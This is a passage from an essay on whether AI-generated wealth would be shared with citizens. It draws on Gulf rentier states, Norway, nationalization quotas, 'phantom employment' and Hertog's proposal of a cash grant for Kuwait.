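The remaining incentive to neglect citizens matters less than it seems. Oil still freed Qaboos from needing taxpayers, but he wanted to survive, so he gave Omanis clinics. The incentive becomes dangerous only if the threat to the ruler passes and he can then withdraw what he gave.

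Oman is evidence against such reversals. Its leftist movements had virtually disappeared by the late 1970s, and the government still provides generous services. Eibl and Hertog think welfare lasts because cutting it gives opponents something to rally around, but that only deters a ruler who still fears opponents. Cuts can also be selective. *Refinancing the Rentier State* (2021) asked Qataris to choose between competing subsidies and kinds of state spending, and found a clear order of priorities. A government that knew this order could first cut what citizens would miss least.

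Drago and Laine describe the danger as a return to repression. In Eibl and Hertog's data, however, repression increased after every type of threat, in states with and without oil, and oil-rich rulers continued to use force while they built schools.

The most serious objection is that AI could remove rulers' reason for sharing by improving surveillance and force. According to Eibl and Hertog, rulers don't rely on repression alone because security forces may defect or the conflict may escalate. A ruler who could detect nearly every plot and send drones that never defect would have much less to fear. But AI could also make generosity very cheap. A ruler who could keep everyone comfortable for 1% of his income might do so to avoid even a small risk of unrest. Drago and Laine respond that greed and competition have no natural limit, so people should distrust any arrangement that leaves them without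 power.

Oil states can't settle this disagreement. Every ruler in Eibl and Hertog's data depended on human soldiers and police, and every movement could recruit people to fight. More countries or better statistics would not help, because no country has ever lacked both conditions. The data do refute the claims that rents always lead to neglect or always lead to generosity. Still, extending the results to AI income is risky. The effect disappeared when Eibl and Hertog replaced oil with mineral rents or foreign aid, perhaps because those incomes are much smaller.

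### Would democracies share AI income?

Drago and Laine think democracy is probably necessary for avoiding the curse, and Norway is their best example. When it discovered oil in 1969, it had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had an efficient, largely honest civil service. Its sovereign wealth fund now holds over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine also cite research that found most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those already fairly democratic did not. If AI works the same way, institutions have to be in place before the money arrives. *Position* similarly urges governments to pass AI taxes early, before they lose the incentive to help their citizens.

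But Norway never stopped needing its workers. Oil provides about 30% of government revenue, and most of the rest depends on people having jobs. The fund couldn't replace their wages either, since paying out 3% of it each year would give each Norwegian about $9,000.

Barnett and colleagues are more confident about democracies in general. They expect the century-long rise in social spending to continue, and argue that the wealthy can't stop it. Campaign spending has only small effects on how people vote. If the rich controlled politics, they would have abolished progressive income taxes and cut the social programs that are now the largest items in most budgets. This is good evidence that the rich don't always get their way, but it comes from economies where the rich needed workers, which they wouldn't under full automation.

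The Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that this need built the welfare state. Industrialization brought a threat of socialist revolution, and governments introduced pensions, unemployment insurance and public health care to prevent it. If machines replaced workers and soldiers, elites would have an incentive to undo such reforms and none to support a UBI. He considers this outcome unlikely but catastrophic. Eibl and Hertog cite research that supports his history, finding that threats from the left led European elites to expand welfare before the Second World War and during the Cold War.

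The distribution of social spending suggests that votes matter too. Much of it goes to retired and disabled people, who can't strike and whose labor employers aren't seeking. If only economic importance counted, their benefits should have been the easiest to cut. One could answer that pensioners worked for decades first, and that younger workers support pensions because they expect to collect them. No democracy has yet had a majority of voters who never worked, so the historical trend doesn't distinguish the power of votes from the power of labor.

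*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, argues against fears of disempowerment on the grounds that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. In Drago and Laine's view, this assumes what it needs to prove, because citizens can remove their leaders only as long as the leaders need them for the economy and the army. They use ancient weapons as an example. When weapons were made of bronze, which was scarce, a small warrior elite could dominate. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole armies, and power and wealth then spread more widely.

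They concede that culture and institutions change slowly, though they expect incentives to outweigh them in the long run. How long that takes matters. Another LessWrong critic thought the economic effects were too weak or slow to be the main danger, and worried more about AI-enabled coups, propaganda and lobbying. The reply was that coups and lobbying become easier as people lose their economic role.

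Some writers would rather give people a new source of power than trust governments to keep paying them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that shared wealth "can prove fleeting if governments later withhold that wealth", and recommends giving people leverage like workers' ability to withhold their labor. In the model in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026), once AI can do every essential task, computing hardware and robots become the bottleneck, and nearly all income goes to their owners. The paper concludes that lasting reductions in inequality require spreading either the capital or the income from it, for example through a UBI funded by capital taxes.

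Barnett and colleagues think that even small investments would support most families, because the economy would grow so much. Growiec and colleagues note that US stock ownership is highly concentrated, with a Gini coefficient above 0.9, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means that one person owns everything. Both could be right, since a tiny share of a vast economy might pay for a comfortable life even as inequality rose sharply. People who own nothing would still depend on the government. Giving them shares would protect them better than a yearly payment, because a government can let a payment lapse but would have to confiscate shares, though a government with no reason to fear its citizens could do that too.

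## Guaranteed jobs and cash payments: what Gulf policies show

Shares and yearly payments would give people an income that doesn't depend on a job. Gulf governments have mostly tied income to jobs by paying citizens through government posts. For thirty years they have also tried to move citizens into private firms, and the results show how people respond when the terms change. No Gulf state has replaced its government jobs with cash, so the evidence on doing so comes from Hertog's simulation for Kuwait. Two writers who know Kuwait have also described how guaranteed jobs affect people.

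### Why quotas produced phantom jobs

In the Gulf, a nationalization policy is a quota, fee or subsidy meant to move citizens into private-sector jobs held by foreigners. Quotas came first. From 1995, Bahrain required new companies to employ 20% citizens in their first year and to raise that share by five percentage points a year until it reached 50%. Companies often missed such quotas or negotiated them with local officials.

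Quotas leave citizens more expensive to employ than migrants, so firms have a reason to evade them. Suppose a firm must employ one citizen to keep its work visas (all figures invented). A citizen who does the job costs $4,000 a month. If the firm instead pays a citizen $800 to stay at home and hires a migrant for $1,500 to do the work, it spends only $2,300. An inspector who checks the payroll finds a registered citizen with a real salary. The $800 is in effect a private tax on foreign labor, paid to the citizen. Hertog calls this arrangement "phantom employment" and found it across the region.

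Saudi Arabia's Nitaqat program of 2011 set more realistic quotas for each industry and size of firm, and denied work visas to firms that missed them. About half a million Saudis joined private payrolls in two years, a 70% increase. The number of Saudis employed in construction doubled to about 300,000, but interviews suggested that phantom jobs were especially common there. The government at first gave firms extra credit for hiring women, but dropped this after it seemed to produce even more phantom jobs. The program also appears to have doubled the rate at which firms closed.

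### Oman before and after 2011

Oman combined quotas with measures that changed the cost of hiring citizens relative to foreigners. It charged employers 7% of foreign workers' wages to fund training for citizens, and from late 2006 it let foreigners change jobs without their employer's permission. The number of Omanis in private jobs rose by 138% from 2003 to 2010, and their pay kept up with inflation. Saudi Arabia had the same oil boom but kept its sponsorship rules. The number of Saudis in private jobs rose by only 22%, and their real pay fell.

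Hertog thinks the levy and foreigners' new mobility probably contributed. Pay for foreign professionals in Oman rose 11% in 2007, which would have made citizens more competitive. But the mobility rule came about halfway through the period, so it can't explain the earlier growth. Quotas and training subsidies were also in effect, and the economy was growing so fast that the number of foreign workers rose from 400,000 to 950,000. The Saudi comparison makes it unlikely that the oil boom explains everything, but it can't isolate the effect of one rule.

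In February 2011, during the unrest across the Arab world, Oman announced 35,000 new government jobs, and a reported 37,000 Omanis resigned from private jobs to seek them. The government also raised the minimum wage for citizens from 120 to 200 rials a month. The year before, 72% of Omanis in private jobs had earned less than 200. In March it created an unemployment benefit of 150 rials, and about half of Omanis in private jobs had earned less than that. Over 60,000 people then quit private jobs, according to press reports, and the number of Omanis in private employment stopped growing.

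The new jobs and the benefit gave citizens reasons to leave private firms, and the minimum wage gave firms a reason not to hire them. Oman also sped up work permits for foreigners, so nobody can say how much of the halt the government jobs alone caused. The reported total of 97,000 departures is probably too high. Fewer than 200,000 Omanis had private jobs, so losing that many would have cut their private employment by about half, but it only stopped growing. Some people may appear in both counts, or firms may have quickly found replacements.

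Even so, the episode is useful evidence about motivation. The Omanis who resigned had been working for low pay, and between January and March their alternative to those jobs changed while their schooling and upbringing stayed the same.

### Fees and wage subsidies

Bahrain planned to charge firms 75 dinars a month for each foreign worker. After businesses protested, it charged 10, far less than the pay gap of 200 to 400 dinars between citizens and foreigners. In 2011 it suspended the fee and announced 20,000 jobs in the interior ministry, equal to 40% of the number of citizens officially on the public payroll.

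Kuwait has gone furthest with subsidies. Since 2001 it has paid a supplement to citizens who work for private firms, and by 2013 the supplement for an unmarried graduate was $2,800 a month. In the first decade the number of Kuwaitis in private jobs grew about fivefold, to 70,000. Quotas may explain some of the growth, and some of the jobs existed only on paper, but Hertog judged that many were genuine.

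However, the number was still only about 74,000 in 2024. Kuwait had nearly doubled the supplement in 2013, but only after giving government employees very large raises. This matters for a UBI, which would also top up private wages, because a supplement can't draw many people out of government jobs if the government keeps raising pay for those jobs.

### Saudi Arabia since 2025

Unemployment among Saudi citizens fell from 7.2% at the end of 2025 to 6.4% in early 2026, close to the record low of 6.3%, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *بطالة السعوديين تنخفض خلال الربع الأول قرب أدنى مستوى تاريخي* (2026). The rate for women reached a record low of 9%. Al-Eqtisadiah reported that in the second quarter, despite the war in the region, citizens' unemployment was 6.5%, 0.3 points lower than a year before. The 3% rate in the headline of Narayanan (2026), *Saudi Arabia unemployment falls to 3% as labor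 market expands*, is less informative because it includes foreigners, most of whom need a job to stay in the country.

These are good results, but only about 45% of working-age Saudis are employed, because so many are outside the labor force. The government has used quotas, reserved professions, fees and subsidies together, so the results don't show which of them worked.

### Citizens without government jobs

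Government jobs also divide citizens. Hertog's *When rentier patronage breaks down* (2025) studies "outsider" citizens, mostly young, who cannot get a government job and must compete with low-paid migrants. Populations have grown faster than governments can afford to hire, and governments rarely dismiss existing employees. In *The end of the old social contract in the Gulf* (2023), Hertog writes that young people in Bahrain, Oman and Saudi Arabia have lost the job guarantee their parents had. Kuwait, Qatar and the UAE can still afford one, though he expects them to face similar problems eventually. State hiring in the Gulf often excludes women too, according to LSE's page on his Kuwait project.

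Hertog argues that outsiders now form a social class with its own interests, which rentier state theory did not predict. He thinks the split between citizens with and without government jobs helps explain unrest in the region since the late 2000s. Governments responded to the 2011 protests with jobs, which fits this view. Saudi Arabia created 300,000 public posts in 2012 alone. *The Arab Spring Effect on Labor Politics in Bahrain and Oman* (2015) adds that both countries sped up nationalization policies. But rulers may offer jobs whatever the protesters want, and Bahrain's sectarian divisions were a separate grievance.

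His most surprising finding is that some labor organizations representing outsiders have begun to show solidarity with migrants. They have a practical reason, since employers find it harder to use migrants against citizens when migrants earn more and can quit. It is unclear how far this solidarity goes. In Jadaliyya's *Migrant Workers and Labor Unions in the Gulf*, Karim Radhi points to laws that restrict migrants' union membership and questions whether the unions want to include them. DW's *Growing Gulf states culture clash pits migrants vs. locals* (2025) reports rising tension as citizens and migrants compete for the same jobs. A Subway restaurant in the UAE caused a national scandal with a job advertisement aimed at Emiratis.

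Citizens in richer states worry as well. In Al Hussein's *Reforms or deforms?* (2025), middle-class Emiratis said they felt pushed out of secure government work into precarious private jobs, and some feared that citizens and foreigners would trade places. Ennis's *Citizenship without Belonging?* found that many young Omanis feel they don't belong in much of their own country's private sector.

### Paying citizens without employing them

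In *The case for an Arabian universal basic income* (The Jordan Times, 2020), Hertog proposes that governments keep sharing oil income, but through a monthly cash grant for every adult citizen instead of jobs and cheap energy. They would fund the grant by raising energy prices, halting government hiring and gradually shrinking the public workforce. He rules out mass layoffs as politically unrealistic.

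An invented example shows why he prefers a grant. A private firm offers a woman $2,000 a month. Her gain from accepting depends on what the state pays her now and whether those payments would stop if she took the job.

| What the state provides | Income without the private job | Income with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ministry job paying $3,500 | $3,500 | $2,000 | −$1,500 |
| A $1,000 benefit for the unemployed | $1,000 | $2,000 | +$1,000 |
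| A $1,000 grant for everyone | $1,000 | $3,000 | +$2,000 |

She has to give up the ministry salary or the benefit to take the job, but she keeps the grant. She might also accept a lower wage than before. But a firm that could hire a migrant for $1,000 would still have a reason to do so, so Hertog also wants migrants to be able to change employers freely.

### The Kuwait simulation

Hertog (2020), in *Reforming wealth distribution in Kuwait*, worked out what such a grant would cost and who would gain. According to his slides, *Reforming the Gulf rentier state*, cutting energy subsidies by 1.8 billion dinars a year (about $5.9 billion) would fund a monthly payment of 112 dinars (roughly $370) to every Kuwaiti, including children.

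He prefers unequal grants because government employees already receive a large share of the oil income through their salaries. Government employees would get about $200 a month to cover higher energy bills, while other adults would get $700 and children $230. He acknowledges that this would not buy a comfortable life.

All the types of household Hertog modeled would gain, even if they used as much energy as before. The gain would be 1,409 dinars per family member a year for couples in the lowest spending group with no government job, but only 26 for couples in the highest group who both worked for the government. Citizens can all gain because foreigners and firms would also lose cheap energy but get no grant. Hertog estimates that the loss to foreign households would be small, and urges Kuwait to enforce its minimum wage so that none of them fall into energy poverty.

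The effect on work is less certain. Kuwaitis earned about $1,400 a month more in government than in private jobs, and the unequal grants would close $500 of that gap. Hertog calculates that cutting the public payroll by 10% could add $650 a month to adults' grants. If only adults outside government received the addition, the gap would fall to $250, but the government would have to shrink its workforce first.

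The grants would also go mostly to people without jobs. His figures imply that about 410,000 adult Kuwaitis did not work for the government, of whom 64,000 had private-sector jobs in 2018. The rest were students, pensioners, people at home and the unemployed.

### Would it work?

A common objection to a UBI is that people will work less. Hertog replies that idle government jobs already do more harm than a grant would. This is convincing for people who would otherwise take a ministry job, but weaker for the roughly 350,000 adults with neither a public nor a private job, who would receive new money and have less need to look for work. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and The Spoke's *Downsides to Universal Basic Income?* reports that only 1% of them work less because of it. But that dividend is usually $1,000 to $2,000 a year, while Hertog's plan would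 pay $8,400.

A harder problem is that governments may not stop hiring, and a grant saves money only if they do. Oman, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia all abandoned restraint in 2011 when they feared unrest, so citizens could end up with both the grant and the jobs. Hertog argues that people would accept less hiring in exchange for a visible, permanent payment. That may be true of outsiders, who have little chance of a ministry job, but parents hoping to place their children in one may object.

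Courtney Freer reported on a 2021 workshop where other specialists discussed the plan. Michael Herb, a political scientist, stressed that reforms had to be acceptable to the public, particularly in Kuwait, which then had the Gulf's most active parliament (the emir suspended it in 2024). Tim Callen of the IMF agreed that cash distorts the economy less than government jobs, but noted that few countries had successfully made the change. He added that Kuwait, Qatar and the UAE could introduce grants most easily. Those states can still afford to hire their citizens, so they have the least reason to change. *From Oil Wells to Citizens' Wealth* (Kaznacheev, 2026) considers Alaska's dividend a great success and observes that almost no one has copied it.

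Gulf constitutions also pose a legal obstacle. Kuwait's requires the state to "make work available to citizens", and Freer found similar language in the other five. A government could argue that private jobs satisfy this requirement, but a citizen with a grant and no job offer could argue that the state had not met it.

Replacing energy subsidies with grants would not reduce Kuwait's dependence on oil either. Oil brings in about 90% of government revenue, and wages and subsidies took over 80% of the 2024–25 budget, according to Alhajraf's *Scenarios for electricity subsidy reform in the state of Kuwait*. Since the initial grants would use up everything saved on energy, the budget would improve only when the payroll shrank. Part of the saving would also depend on exporting the fuel Kuwait no longer burned at home, which would have been difficult during the war of 2026.

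A more generous Kuwaiti proposal, described in Arab Times, would pay each adult citizen $50,000 a year. Hertog's figures imply about 750,000 adults, so this would cost about $37 billion a year, six times as much as his initial plan. By 2025 Hertog was recommending wage supplements alongside a UBI, in Strategy&'s *Redefining the social contract*. Kuwait's experience suggests that the supplements would help only if government pay stopped rising.

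### Life in a Kuwaiti sinecure

Selma Khalil worked in Kuwait in 2017 on an internship program meant to prepare citizens for private-sector jobs. In The Spoke she compares the country to "an automated society which runs on UBI", because the average Kuwaiti lives well no matter how they work. Government employees are almost never fired, and promotion depends on seniority. In her experience nobody celebrates innovation or reprimands inefficiency. She thinks schools should teach people to value effort for its own sake, through crafts and culture, since money no longer gives them a reason to improve.

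Bryn Barnard, who taught art at an international high school in Kuwait, gives a harsher account for ICWA. Some of his students could not tie their shoes, because maids had always done it for them. Students paid teachers to write their term papers and went to a market of migrant-run workshops for their craft projects. In 2023 the government punished four education ministry employees for selling exam answers to at least 400 students. Absenteeism was chronic in government offices, and one employee had drawn a salary for over a decade without turning up.

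But Barnard also found Kuwaitis among his most creative and adventurous students. Kuwait has a thriving television industry, and he describes artists who used government support to build careers. One painter, Shurooq Amin, is famous abroad for work that the Kuwaiti authorities shut down as pornographic. Fahed Al-Habib studied film on a government scholarship, then gave up state support and worked his way up in Hollywood to visual effects producer at Marvel.

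These accounts can't show what a secure income does to people, because Barnard's students not only expected a government job but also had rich families, had servants to do their chores and could buy their homework. Any of these might explain why a student didn't learn. Kuwait's poor results in international tests, which Barnard also cites, don't separate the causes either. A better study would compare pupils from equally rich families with different chances of a government job, or follow the same people before and after they got one.

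The differences between boys and girls come closest. As Hertog noted, low achievement is mainly a problem among male citizens, and women have often had less access to government jobs. Brothers and sisters share a family income and often the same servants, so wealth alone can't explain why boys do worse. But boys also lag behind girls in many countries without guaranteed jobs. The Omani resignations are better evidence that job offers affect what people choose to do, though they don't show whether a secure job erodes skills over many years.

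### If machines did the government's work

If machines eventually did all the work in ministries as well as in firms, the lesson from Oman would no longer apply, because there would be no private jobs for government jobs to draw people away from. For the same reason, it would matter little that people keep Hertog's grant when they take a job.

His argument about fairness would still hold, and his argument about cost would become stronger. Today a ministry gets some useful work from its employees, but under full automation every post would be a sinecure. If governments protected existing employees, as Gulf governments have, people with posts would keep them when money ran short, and young people would not get one. A grant for everyone would avoid that, but it would also make the cost of each additional citizen visible. In Fair Observer's *FO Talks*, Barnard describes growing pressure in Kuwait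 to narrow citizenship as budgets tighten.

Quotas would probably fail in the same way. If a law required firms to employ people, a firm with cheap machines would have even more reason to pay someone to stay at home. This phantom employment would be a crude basic income, available only to people a firm had chosen to register.

A union can help citizens without posts by campaigning for better pay for the migrants who undercut them, and the migrants have every reason to join in. An economy run by AI would have no equivalent to this alliance, because machines have no wages to raise. People without posts would instead have to demand a tax on the machines or a share in owning them.

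The effect on skills would be the hardest to predict. Kuwaitis with a secure income can still leave and find out what their abilities are worth elsewhere, as Al-Habib did. Barnard points out that no one would have that option in a world without work.
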